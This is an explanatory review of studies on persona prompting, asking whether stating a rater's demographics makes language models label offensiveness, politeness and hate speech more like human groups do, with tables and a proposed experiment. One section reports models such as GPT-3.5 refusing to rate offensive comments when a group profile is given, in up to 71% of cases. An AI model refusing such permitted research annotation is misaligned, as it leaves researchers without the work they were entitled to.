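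The losses persisted in several checks. Many texts had only one Black rater, so Occhipinti and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters and the models. The estimated loss for Black women on offensiveness stayed between 0.051 and 0.132 in 95% of the samples. They also tried an interview-style prompt, in which the model states its profile in the first person. For the instruction-tuned models, this made the average effect negative for all sixteen groups tested. Refusals can't explain the losses, since almost all the probability went to the five answer letters with or without a profile.

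Sun and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, with more improvements on offensiveness than on politeness, but they used older models and compared averages. Their three most recent open models, Llama 3.1, Mistral 0.3 and Qwen 2.5, showed the same racial pattern as Occhipinti and colleagues' models. On offensiveness, a White profile reduced the error of all three, while a Black profile increased it by 0.06, 0.31 and 0.27 points respectively. Sun and colleagues suspect that stricter safety training makes newer models respond worse to such prompts, partly through refusals. Refusals may have contributed in Mistral, which gave no valid rating for 24.3% of comments with the Black profile, but Qwen failed to give one for only 1.3% and Llama for 0.9%.

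### Base and instruction-tuned models

Every instruction-tuned model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Occhipinti and colleagues had both versions of eleven models, so they could check whether instruction tuning changes the effect of a profile.

Naming a group apparently does bring the model closer to that group's ratings. Profiles increased the average similarity to the group's ratings for ten of the eleven base models, and the average effect across those models was positive for every group, including Black raters. Base models spread their probability widely over the five labels, which might have produced the gain artificially. To rule this out, Occhipinti and colleagues checked how often a model's most probable label was also the group's most common one, which doesn't depend on how widely the probability is spread. The gain was 0.032 on this measure, compared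 with 0.014 on the original one.

This still doesn't show that base models capture the groups' views better. The models' offensiveness ratings were too high and their politeness ratings too low, and almost every profile lowered the former and raised the latter. The profiles may simply have moved the ratings closer to a typical rater's. A placebo prompt, such as one giving a house number, could have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

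The base models' offensiveness ratings with the Black and White profiles were 0.075 apart, close to the real gap of 0.070, while the instruction-tuned models exaggerated the gap. But on politeness, the base models also had the two groups in the wrong order.

The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the instruction-tuned models received the prompt in a chat format and the base models received it as plain text. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore call instruction-tuning a *possible* source of the harm. The finding doesn't justify switching to base models, either. Without profiles, instruction-tuned models were on average 0.077 closer to human ratings than base models were, while adding a profile brought base models only 0.014 closer.

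Among the instruction-tuned models, size correlated strongly with similarity to people's ratings (r = 0.85), but across all 23 models, it had almost no correlation with the gain from a profile (r = 0.016). The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the pattern may not extend to the strongest models of 2026.

### Offensive and hateful posts

In experiments on hate speech and other abusive language, some gains also have little to do with the group named in the prompt. In one experiment, reported in *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, Draetta, Lo and colleagues (2025) gave five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the gender, race and political leaning of each rater. The models labelled posts as offensive or not, and the researchers compared the labels with 3,094 judgments by 176 people.

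The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the same label with the full profile as without one in 97.5% of cases. It did best when given only race and politics, which corrected 72 labels but changed 48 from right to wrong. This improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Of the 120 labels that became right or wrong, 95 changed from "offensive" to "not offensive" and 25 changed the other way. Llama had been labelling too many posts as offensive, so a general move towards "not offensive" would have increased its accuracy even if Llama had ignored who the raters were. In Occhipinti and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most profiles raised offensiveness ratings.

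Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, and these also labelled too many posts as harmful. The study used 500 posts from HateXplain, a dataset whose labels are "normal", "offensive" and "hate speech", and 21 profiles that each stated one attribute. Eleven of the profiles significantly reduced Mistral Medium's average error, while 16 significantly increased Qwen3 32B's. GPT-OSS 120B changed the least.

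HateXplain doesn't include its raters' demographics, so these figures measure accuracy against the majority label, not group alignment. Mistral's gain again seems to have been a general correction. Its average error fell from 0.72 labels to 0.55 when the prompt described an atheist, and by almost the same amount when it described someone who is not lonely, a trait with no obvious connection to judging hate speech. The best profiles were also similar whether a post was about gender, race or religion, and the error fell most on posts that targeted no group, most of which were labelled normal.

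Yang and colleagues tested group alignment on commonsense questions and film reviews labelled by people from six groups defined by age and ethnicity. Stating a group's attributes did not significantly improve the match with its labels, and Qwen3's score on the film reviews fell by 9.2 points with the profile of a young Black woman. The three models' labels hardly varied between profiles (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.98), so no profile could improve the match much.

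The researchers also asked the models and the people which words had led them to their label. Adding profiles did not significantly improve the match between the models' words and the people's words, even for Mistral on HateXplain, where the profiles had made the labels more accurate.

### Disagreeing as much as people do

Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, tested whether models reproduce the disagreement between groups. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which people labelled nearly 40,000 online comments. For pairs of groups such as men and women, they calculated Cohen's kappa between the two groups' majority labels, then between the labels a model gave under each group's profile. In a second version of the prompt, the model played a member of one group and predicted how the other group would label the comment.

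| Groups compared | People | Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, predicting the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.649 | 0.678 | 0.258 | 0.861 |
| White and Black | 0.760 | 0.707 | 0.512 | 0.809 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.000 | 0.732 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.812 | 0.328 | 0.209 | 0.710 |
| Straight and gay | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.803 |

Nemo, a model from Mistral and Nvidia, came close to the human figures for every pair except liberals and conservatives. But two profiles can disagree as often as two groups of people do while disagreeing about different comments, so Piot and Parapar are too generous when they suggest that Nemo may be the best calibrated option where group differences matter. In another of the study's tests, Nemo's labels with a profile agreed with people's majority labels no better than chance, with kappas just below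 zero.

Llama's profiles disagreed far more than the real groups did. When it predicted the other group's labels instead, its kappas rose above the human ones for three of the five pairs. Piot and Parapar point out that this can mean the model has understated real differences between groups.

The second version of the prompt greatly increased Llama's agreement with raters, but most of the improvement was not specific to men. When Llama played a woman predicting men's labels, its kappa with men's majority label was 0.425, compared with 0.033 when it played a woman giving her own opinion. Its kappa with the majority of *all* raters rose almost as much, from 0.035 to 0.391. The second version may largely have reversed a drop in agreement caused by the first, since Llama without any profile had agreed reasonably well with people on a smaller set of comments.

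Human raters' agreement with others depended on whether a comment targeted their own group. Black raters' agreement with everyone else, measured by kappa, was 0.195 higher for comments that targeted Black people than for other comments, and gay raters' was 0.207 higher for comments that targeted gay people. Agreement was lower among White raters, among men and among women when their own group was the target. Llama's labels changed in the same direction as people's for the Black and gay profiles, but none of the three models reproduced the whole pattern.

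A 2026 conference abstract published by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, reports a compatible result on the same corpus. Demographic profiles made models less confident in their labels but did not bring those labels closer to the ones people gave.

### Better estimates of averages

The strongest evidence in favour of profiles comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They argue that earlier studies often missed the benefit because they scored predictions for individual people. If n people rate a text, the expected squared error of a predicted average is

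error = model's error + σ² / n

where σ² is the variance of the personal differences that demographics can't explain. This second part shrinks as n grows, so a small improvement in the first becomes visible.

Wang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on three datasets. One was POPQUORN's offensiveness task, with the ratings reduced to "offensive" or "not offensive". In one condition, the model received the rater's profile. In another, it also had to reason about how a person with that profile might react to the text. These are the averages across models and datasets:

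| Measure | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals (higher is better) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Squared error for groups (lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Squared error for all raters of a text (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Profiles made no real difference to the error for individual raters, but they clearly reduced the error for groups, and even more so for all raters together. The larger reduction for all raters is odd if profiles help by giving the models information about particular groups, because differences between groups partly cancel out in an overall average. Profiles also improved the models' direct estimates of how people in general would see a text, although those estimates shouldn't depend on who the individual rater is.

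Part of the gain may come from profiles making the model's labels more varied. Without a profile, the model receives the same prompt for every rater of a text and tends to give the same label each time. Suppose 40% of people find a comment offensive and the model always labels it "not offensive". The predicted share who find it offensive is 0, and the squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. If adding profiles changed the label for a random 20% of raters, the predicted share would be 0.2 and the squared error would fall to 0.04, even though the changes were unrelated to the raters' views. Shuffling the profiles among the raters, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in their 2023 experiment, would show how much of the gain depends on giving each rater the right profile.

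Variety probably isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also had the models predict whether the person described would be more or less likely than people in general to find the text offensive. These predictions reflected real differences between groups when the models first reasoned about how the text relates to that person's background, but rarely did when the prompt only stated the profile, as in most of the experiments on POPQUORN.

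## Which features of a task decide how far a stated identity moves the label?

Stating a rater's identity seems to change models' labels most on tasks where almost any change to the prompt would change them, probably in part because those tasks offer more labels to choose from. Whether the stated identity makes the labels more accurate has more to do with how strongly identity affects people's own answers. Neither point fully explains why GPT-4o and Claude shifted more on politeness than on offensiveness, because those two tasks also differ in their texts, raters and what they ask about.

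### How strongly identity predicts people's answers

If people's answers don't depend on age or race, telling a model either one won't improve its predictions. Hu and Collier tested this with survey data, where some answers depend heavily on the respondent. They took 600 respondents' answers to 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies and fitted regressions that predicted the answers from the respondents' attributes. The attributes explained 66% of the variation in approval of the president's handling of the economy, for example, but 24% of the variation in views on whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt. Hu and Collier then put the same attributes into a prompt and calculated how much of the variation the models' predictions explained.

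The models explained more of the variation in answers on questions where the regression explained more. One of the best models, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 DPO, explained about 81% as much as the regression, so where the regression explained 60% of the variation, the model would explain about 49%. No model explained more than the regression, which had the advantage of being trained on the real answers. Where the regression explained less than 10%, the models' predictions often explained nothing. Both POPQUORN rating tasks are well below 10%.

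The survey questions were about politics, and training text presumably contains far more about how Americans of different backgrounds vote than about how they rate office emails. The experiment also measured accuracy, which is weak evidence of how far the labels shifted.

Hu and Collier also had six large models from 2023 predict individual ratings of 600 texts from each of four annotation datasets. Three of the datasets use five-point scales, so their results are comparable. The error below is the average distance between the model's label and the person's rating, in scale points, and a negative change means that profiles reduced the error. The last column leaves out Llama 2 70B, the only base model, whose error on the smaller toxicity dataset fell from 1.70 to 0.91 with profiles.

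| Task | Variation explained by attributes | Change in error, six models | Change in error, without Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, larger dataset | 20% | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Toxicity, smaller dataset | 3% | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Politeness, POPQUORN | 3% | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Without the base model, profiles reduced error only on the dataset where attributes made the most difference to people's ratings. Even there, the profiles seem to have moved the models' ratings towards the right general level without helping the models tell one rater from another. When profiles were added, the share of variation in people's ratings that the remaining five models explained fell or stayed the same. Raising or lowering all of a model's ratings by the same amount changes its error but not that share.

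Beck and colleagues found a similar result with 17 models from 2022 and 2023. On comments from news sites, profiles raised the accuracy of Meta's OPT-IML 30B from 58% to 64%, even though the profiles came from the raters of a different dataset. Across their experiments, labels that changed more did not become more accurate, and the correlation was, if anything, slightly negative (−0.16, p = 0.08).

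The link between identity and human ratings also poorly explains the gap between POPQUORN's two tasks, because GPT-4o and Claude shifted more on politeness than on offensiveness, even though the link is weaker for politeness. The link better matches the differences *between* profiles that Occhipinti and colleagues measured, which were larger on offensiveness.

For single attributes, the evidence is mixed. In Hu and Collier's politeness sample, removing age from the regression lowered the variation explained by 1.9 percentage points, while removing race lowered it by 0.4 and education by 0.2. Claude's politeness shift also varied most with age, but it varied almost as much with education, which made hardly any difference to people's ratings.

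### Texts that people disagree about

Beck and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how much people disagreed about a text and how much a model's labels for it varied between profiles, although a profile might be expected to have more effect when a text has no obvious label. Kendall's τ, which compares how two measures rank the same items, was 0.07. Leaving ties aside, this means that in a pair of texts, the one people disagreed about more also had the more varied model labels about 53 or 54% of the time, against 50% by chance.

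The true relation may be somewhat stronger. Most texts had only a few human ratings, which made disagreement hard to measure. Beck and colleagues also divided the variance of the ratings by their average, so on a scale that starts at 1, ratings of 1, 1 and 2 counted as over three times as much disagreement as ratings of 4, 4 and 5.

Predicting only whether a text would cause any disagreement produced a seemingly better result. The labels that Flan-T5 11B, a Google model, gave under different profiles predicted this with an average F1 of 0.62. But a high F1 is easy to get when most texts cause disagreement. If 80% of them did, answering "yes" every time would score 0.89.

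Hu and Collier used entropy and standard deviation to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. Entropy rises as ratings spread over more labels, and standard deviation rises as the ratings lie further apart. Ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 have fairly high entropy (1.52 bits) but a low standard deviation (0.75), because people disagree often but only slightly. Ratings of 0, 4, 4, 4 and 0 have lower entropy (0.97 bits) and a much higher standard deviation (1.96). Hu and Collier sorted texts from the larger toxicity dataset into four categories, by whether entropy and standard deviation were each high or low, and took 600 from each.

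Profiles reduced the error of four 70-billion-parameter models most on texts where raters often disagreed, but only slightly. The pattern was similar for POPQUORN's politeness ratings, though not every difference between categories was significant. Hu and Collier suggest that models can adjust a label to suit a profile, but not drastically, so a profile might move a label from 3 to 4, which helps little if the rater chose 0.

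This shows where small changes help, not where profiles cause the most change. Beck and colleagues found no text whose label changed in all 17 models, so whether a profile changes a label depends heavily on the model as well as the text.

### More labels, more changes

The table below compares Beck and colleagues' seven datasets. Alpha measures agreement between the human raters. The next two columns give the percentage of labels that changed when the prompt included profiles, first for the median of the 17 models and then for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Each model's percentage is for the profile that changed its labels most, which could contain one attribute or all five. The last column shows how many of InstructGPT's labels changed when Beck and colleagues paraphrased the instruction, with no profile in either version.

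| Task and texts | Labels | Alpha | Profile, median model | Profile, InstructGPT | Paraphrase, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, tweets | 5 | 0.11 | 36.6% | 36.6% | 16% |
| Toxicity, forum comments | 5 | 0.13 | 34.7% | 17.3% | 19% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 4 | 0.59 | 29.1% | 7.9% | 3% |
| Stance, news on global warming | 3 | 0.33 | 23.4% | 17.1% | 7% |
| Stance, tweets | 3 | 0.58 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 10% |
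| Hate speech, posts on Gab | 2 | 0.25 | 17.7% | 5.5% | 2% |
| Toxicity, news comments | 2 | 0.46 | 14.8% | 8.2% | 5% |

The median percentage of labels that change is lower for tasks with fewer label options, with one tie. Part of this may be arithmetic. Suppose a model places texts evenly along a line from harmless to toxic, and a profile moves every text by 5% of the line's length. With two labels there is one border, so about 5% of the labels change. With five labels there are four borders, so about 20% change, although each text has moved by the same amount.

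Disagreement among raters could also explain the pattern, since the two datasets with five labels also have the lowest alphas. The hate speech tweets are evidence against this, because their raters agreed more than those of any other dataset, yet the median model changed more labels there than on any dataset with two or three labels. But this is only one dataset, and its labels are categories ("sexism", "racism", "both", "neither") rather than degrees. The pattern also varies between models, as InstructGPT's low figure for those tweets shows. A cleaner test would be to merge the five toxicity labels into two after the model has answered, then count the changes again.

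The task itself seems to matter less. The two toxicity datasets are 20 percentage points apart in the median model, although Beck and colleagues used the same profiles for both.

The last two columns suggest that tasks that seem sensitive to identity may largely be tasks where the model's labels are unstable anyway. InstructGPT's labels changed most under a profile on nearly the same datasets where they changed most under a paraphrase, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For OPT-IML 30B, the correlation was about 0.55. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only seven datasets.

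### Room to move on the scale

Both POPQUORN rating tasks have five labels, so the number of labels can't explain the gap between them. Lack of room at the bottom of the offensiveness scale might. Here is an invented example with averages close to the real ones:

| Label | Comments (average 1.9) | Emails (average 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

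A profile that lowers every label by one step has no effect on the five comments already at 1, so the average shift is 0.5 for comments and 1.0 for emails. A profile that raises every label by one step shifts the comments by 1.0 and the emails by 0.9, because one email is already at the top. If half of the profiles lower labels and half raise them, the average shift is 0.75 for comments and 0.95 for emails. The measured shift is therefore about a fifth smaller for comments, even though the model is equally responsive on both tasks.

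The real shifts on offensiveness were about a quarter smaller than on politeness in both GPT-4o and Claude, so a floor effect could be large enough to matter. But a floor effect would shrink the shifts only if many profiles lowered the ratings. In Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, most profiles that stated one attribute raised the average offensiveness rating. Claude's placebo shift was also larger on offensiveness than on politeness, which counts against a floor effect.

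The labels that Schäfer and colleagues published would allow a direct test of whether lack of room on the scale causes the gap. If it does, the gap should disappear among texts that the model rates in the middle of the scale when given no profile.

The meaning of the lowest label may matter too, though the placebo results count against this. A plain comment about the weather is clearly "not offensive", but a plain email giving the time of a meeting is neither rude nor especially courteous, and the scale in Schäfer and colleagues' prompts has no neutral label between "not polite" and "slightly polite". A small change in the prompt might therefore change the email's label more easily. If so, placebos should also have moved politeness labels much more than offensiveness labels, and they did not.

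### Reddit comments and office emails

POPQUORN has offensiveness ratings only for Reddit comments and politeness ratings only for emails, so any difference between the two tasks could come from the type of text. Beck and colleagues found that shorter texts were associated with more label changes, whatever the task. If the comments and emails differ in length, that could contribute to the difference between tasks.

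The questions put to human raters also differed in setting, and Orlikowski and colleagues kept this difference in their prompts. One prompt asked about a comment on Reddit and the other about an email from a colleague. Raters have to go on working with a colleague but usually don't know the author of a Reddit comment, which could affect how much their own position matters.

Differences in the question's wording can't explain the gap in GPT-4o and Claude, though, because Schäfer and colleagues asked both questions in the same words and changed only the name of the task and the labels. Their prompts mentioned neither Reddit nor a colleague. Wording is a more serious problem for comparisons between the models and the human raters, who knew where each text was supposed to come from.

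Differences in how profiles are worded make studies even harder to compare. Schäfer and colleagues listed the attributes in one sentence, while Orlikowski and colleagues gave each its own phrase or sentence. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and Ahnert, 2025) found that an interview-style format, or a name that hints at the group, can reduce stereotyping and improve alignment. Occhipinti and colleagues found that interview-style profiles reduced alignment in the instruction-tuned models they tested. Hu and Collier saw little variation when they reordered the attributes or rephrased them in five ways. Because these results are so mixed, we can learn very little about the tasks by comparing one study's politeness figure with another's offensiveness figure.

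### Status, distance and broken norms

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* describes politeness as a matter of status and of distance between people, and offensiveness as a violation of social norms. The two are not opposites, since an email that says only "Send me the file" may be impolite without offending anyone.

If models make this distinction, attributes connected with status, such as age, education and occupation, should matter more for politeness. Race and gender might matter more for offensiveness, since many offensive comments attack people for one or the other. The next table gives a rough test. Each figure is the difference, in scale points, between the largest and smallest average group shifts in Schäfer and colleagues' data, excluding groups with fewer than 100 annotations.

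| Attribute | Claude, offensiveness | Claude, politeness | GPT-4o, offensiveness | GPT-4o, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Education | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Occupation | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Race | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gender | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Labels differed by 0.04 to 0.06 between stated favourite colours, so differences in that range are not evidence of a demographic effect. Claude's politeness labels fit the status explanation well, since only the three attributes connected with status are clearly above that range. GPT-4o's politeness labels don't fit the explanation at all. GPT-4o's one large difference, for gender on offensiveness, depends on the small group of non-binary raters.

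The attributes in the prompt could also explain why studies disagree about which task is more sensitive to identity. Schäfer and colleagues stated age, education and occupation along with gender and race, and found larger shifts on politeness. Occhipinti and colleagues stated only gender and race, and found larger differences between groups on offensiveness. If both patterns are real, comparisons between tasks would need to specify which attributes were stated. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the two studies also used different models and measures.

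Beck and colleagues' results offer some support for the idea that stating a rater's race has more effect when the text is likely to be about race. When the task was to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab, stating race alone changed more labels than stating any other single attribute, or all five together, in 7 of the 17 models. This happened in none of the models when the task was to identify the author's position in tweets about controversial subjects.

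The status explanation is also incomplete, because whether an email is polite enough depends on the sender's status relative to the reader's. Schäfer and colleagues' profile describes the reader as retired with a graduate degree but includes nothing about the sender. Claude may instead associate older and more educated people with stricter manners, or with more generous ratings.

### Refusals and safety training

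In some models, safety training affects offensiveness ratings more than politeness ratings. The percentages below show how often GPT-3.5 gave no valid rating in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

| Profile | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Man | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Woman | 16.9% | 0.1% |
| White | 23.1% | 0.3% |
| Asian | 44.8% | 0.2% |
| Black | 71.1% | 6.5% |

The combination of an offensive text and a named group seems to trigger the refusals, since neither has much effect alone. Comparing the tasks only on valid answers would therefore mean comparing nearly all the emails with a minority of the comments. This is a problem for results from GPT-3.5 and, to a lesser extent, Tulu 2 13B. With the Black profile, Tulu 2 13B gave no valid rating for 20.0% of the comments and 9.7% of the emails.

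GPT-4 always gave a rating in the same experiment, and GPT-4o and Claude almost always gave one in Schäfer and colleagues' experiment. Claude's three failures were about copyright, because the texts named famous actors. Refusals therefore can't explain the gap between politeness and offensiveness in GPT-4o and Claude.

Safety training could still have a less visible effect if it taught a model not to treat a text as more or less offensive because of someone's race or gender. The model's offensiveness labels would then stay steady when the prompt includes a profile. This could explain why profiles changed offensiveness labels less than placebos did in Schäfer and colleagues' data, but so could the wording of the placebo prompts.

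Occhipinti and colleagues' results for open models suggest the opposite. Offensiveness ratings with the Black and White profiles were further apart in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models. However, instruction tuning covers much more than safety, and different developers may have trained for different behaviour. To isolate the effect of safety training, a researcher would need two versions of one model that differ only in that training.

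### Who rated which texts

Even the same task can give different results with different raters and texts. Alipour, Sen and colleagues demonstrated this for offensive language in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, which covers five datasets and about 219,000 annotations. They used a regression to predict whether a model would give exactly the same label as a human rater. With the rater's gender and ethnicity and the dataset as predictors, it had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, a rough equivalent of the share of variance explained. Adding the human label itself and three further kinds of information raised this to 0.213:

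- *Difficulty*: how widely the human labels for the text were spread.
- *Sensitivity*: how offensive the rater found the text compared with its other raters.
- *Group agreement*: how close the rater's label was to the average of her own gender or ethnic group.

Difficulty had by far the largest effect of the three. Part of this is unavoidable, because a model that gives a text one label can't match everyone when raters chose five different ones. Alipour and colleagues also calculated all three measures from the labels the model was supposed to match, so the increase to 0.213 partly reflects counting the same disagreement twice. The result still shows how easily a difference in texts or individual raters could look like a difference between groups. The only group difference that appeared in all five datasets was that the models matched Black raters less well than White raters.

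The number of labels probably also matters. In the regression without the extra information, the odds of an exact match were 2.2 to 2.9 times as high in the three datasets with three labels as in the reference dataset, which has five. POPQUORN also has five labels, and its odds were the lowest of all. Differences between datasets were far larger than those between ethnic groups.

Alipour and colleagues' prompts contained no profiles, so their results concern how closely models match people, not how far identity moves a label. The pool of raters could also affect the movement, since Schäfer and colleagues copied their profiles from the people who rated each text, but the difference in age between the pools matters little. People over 65 supplied 14% of the politeness profiles and 11% of the offensiveness profiles, and Claude's politeness labels shifted most for them. If the politeness profiles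 had the same mix of ages as the offensiveness profiles, Claude's average shift would fall by only about 0.004 points, less than a tenth of the gap between the tasks.

The words in the texts may be more important. Besides older raters' stronger reaction to hateful words in POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found other effects that depended on both the rater and the text in a separate hate speech corpus, where again no demographic attribute had a clear effect on its own. In a third dataset, with raters from many countries, roughly 40% of the effects that stood out were of this kind. For example, women seemed to react more strongly than men to slurs related to prostitution.

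If models behave similarly, the average effect of a profile depends on how many such texts a dataset contains. With the same model and question, offensiveness ratings could look highly sensitive to age in a dataset of comments full of slurs but might show no effect in a dataset of sarcastic remarks.

Chance can also create such combinations. In the hate speech corpus, Hindu raters happened to receive more comments with slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters, and they tended to rate these as not hateful. This appeared in the regression as an interaction between religion and language, which Maurer and colleagues attributed to how the comments were distributed among raters. A model trained on such data could learn the same false association.

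### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing data rule out refusals, question wording and the age mix of the profiles as main causes of the gap in GPT-4o and Claude. They can't separate the effect of the type of text from the effect of the concept being rated, because every email came with the politeness question and every comment with the offensiveness question. To separate them, researchers would have to ask both questions about both kinds of text.

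For the models, this needs no new human ratings. A researcher could take POPQUORN's comments and emails, ask for the politeness and the offensiveness of each, and use the same five labels from "not at all" to "very". The prompts should include single attributes as well as full profiles, placebos of similar length and wording, and exact repeats of the unconditioned prompt. Judging by Schäfer and colleagues' costs, this would not be expensive. The explanations lead to different results:

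| Main cause of the gap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Concept | Politeness labels shift more on both comments and emails |
| Type of text | Labels for emails shift more, whichever question the prompt asks |
| Room on the scale | The gap disappears among texts rated in the middle without a profile |
| General instability | Placebos and repeated prompts produce the same gap |
| Safety training | The gap changes between versions of a model with and without it |

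Several causes could act together. For example, a rater's stated age might affect politeness labels for emails, where rank matters, but not for Reddit comments. The experiment could detect this by asking both questions about both kinds of text, if the researcher examines the four combinations separately and records the direction of each shift.

Human ratings are needed to find out whether the shifts follow real differences between people. The same raters should answer both questions about the same texts, ideally on different days, so that someone who has just called a comment offensive doesn't feel obliged to call it impolite as well. Half the raters should start with one question and half with the other. Because each person answers both, a general habit of giving high ratings would largely cancel out when the researcher compares the tasks.

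The study would need more raters than POPQUORN had, but it would still be possible. POPQUORN's roughly 34 Black and 21 Asian raters gave a standard error of 0.160 for the gap between the two groups' offensiveness ratings. Based on that, the study would need about 130 raters in each group, each giving around 50 ratings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.2 points.

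## When can a model stand in for human raters?

A model can sometimes replace a handful of human raters when a researcher needs only a broad group's average rating. It is much less reliable for predicting an individual's choice or how two groups differ. Some researchers want simulated raters to predict one person's label, for example to filter comments for that person. Others want a group's average rating or spread of ratings, and some only want more varied labels than a single prompt produces.

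### Predicting one person's label

A model needs some of a person's labels to predict that person's other labels. In the 2025 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, a number identifying the rater improved predictions more than demographics did on every task. Their dataset, DEMO, combines 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on 21,632 texts. It covers five tasks: rating the politeness of emails, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the intimacy of tweets, the sentiment of tweets, and the safety of chatbot conversations.

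A model can use a rater's identifying number only after training has linked it to that person's rating habits. The training data contained about 29 to 35 ratings per person on four of the tasks, and about 240 on the safety task. Someone who wants to simulate a known rater should therefore expect to collect a few dozen ratings from her first. Even then, Orlikowski and colleagues note that their best models are far from perfect.

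Before any training, the effect of stating the rater's demographics depended on the task. The score averages over the possible labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Stating demographics raised the score of Llama 3 8B by about 3 points out of 100 on politeness, but made no difference or lowered it slightly on the other tasks. With demographics stated, the 70-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher on politeness, intimacy and sentiment, and slightly lower on offensiveness and safety.

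Training on the texts alone raised the score on most tasks, but on offensiveness the trained model scored slightly below the untrained one. One label is so common in the offensiveness data that the trained model learned to predict it almost every time.

Labels from known raters also helped the model reproduce disagreement. Orlikowski and colleagues divided the texts into those with more and less disagreement, and measured how far the predicted distribution of ratings was from the real one. The identifying numbers helped most on the texts with more disagreement. On every task except offensiveness, predictions for these texts became almost as accurate as those for the texts with less disagreement. The identifying numbers only help to predict ratings from people in the training data.

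### Asking for a group's average directly

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for using models. They asked the model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than telling it to play a woman and label the comment.

One study used 120 online comments, each rated by about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. The correct answer was the percentage of each group that called a comment toxic. Other people, who had not seen the ratings, guessed these percentages. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's guess for all three groups, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings of the comment.

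It may seem odd that a model could estimate women's opinions better than a woman's own label does. But if half of all women find a comment toxic, one woman's label puts the share at either 0% or 100%, which is 50 points off either way. A model that answers 30% is only 20 points off. The average of n women's labels has an expected squared error of

error = p × (1 − p) / n

where p is the true share. For p = 0.5, three to five labels give a typical error of 22 to 29 percentage points. Matching them is therefore a modest achievement, though a useful one when the alternative is one or two labels.

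For repeated estimates, whether by people or by a model, Amin and colleagues divide the squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + γ × V + (1 − γ) × V / k

Bias is the average amount by which the estimates are too high or too low, V is how much single estimates vary, γ is how strongly their errors are correlated, and k is the number of estimates. Increasing k reduces only the error from uncorrelated variation. People's guesses vary a lot, so averaging several of them helps at first. A model's estimates hardly vary, so it does well with k = 1 and gains little from repetition, which also doesn't correct any bias it has.

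They conclude that models are most useful when the group is broad, the budget allows only a few human labels, or the available raters don't belong to the group. They expect people to do better for small, specific groups. In a second dataset, on chatbot safety, the error of all 16 models tested grew as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Part of this increase may be due to the human figures, which are less precise for narrower groups because they include fewer people. But for many of the models, the error did not grow when the group narrowed from Gen Z people to Gen Z men with a high school education or less, so narrowness alone doesn't determine the error.

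Letting the models reason before they answered often made the estimates worse. For example, 89% of non-binary raters found a comment calling all men trash toxic, but Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment didn't target non-binary people and estimated 42%. Amin and colleagues call this "criterion drift", because the model applies its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people reacted. Reasoning tended to lower the estimates, which helped models whose estimates were too high without it.

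A model can also estimate each group's percentage fairly well without knowing how groups differ. This was tested by correlating the estimated difference between two groups on each comment with the real difference. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people guessing about their own group and 0.34 for the best model, GPT-5.1 with moderate reasoning. Both correlations are weak, and the gap between them is not significant. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for people but only 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the models, including GPT-5.1 with high reasoning. Chance variation in the human ratings lowers all these correlations, but it affects people and models alike.

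The experiments didn't cover politeness or compare the direct question with role-play. Amin and colleagues cite earlier research in which models described distributions of opinion better than they acted them out, but we still don't know how much the direct question would improve ratings like POPQUORN's.

### How far are models from each group without a profile?

There is less reason to include rater demographics in a prompt if a model's ordinary labels already match all groups about equally well. Brown and colleagues found roughly this in four datasets: POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings and two collections of toxicity ratings. They collected 75,223 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using three prompts per model that did not describe a rater. They then used a regression to predict whether a model's label exactly matched a given person's.

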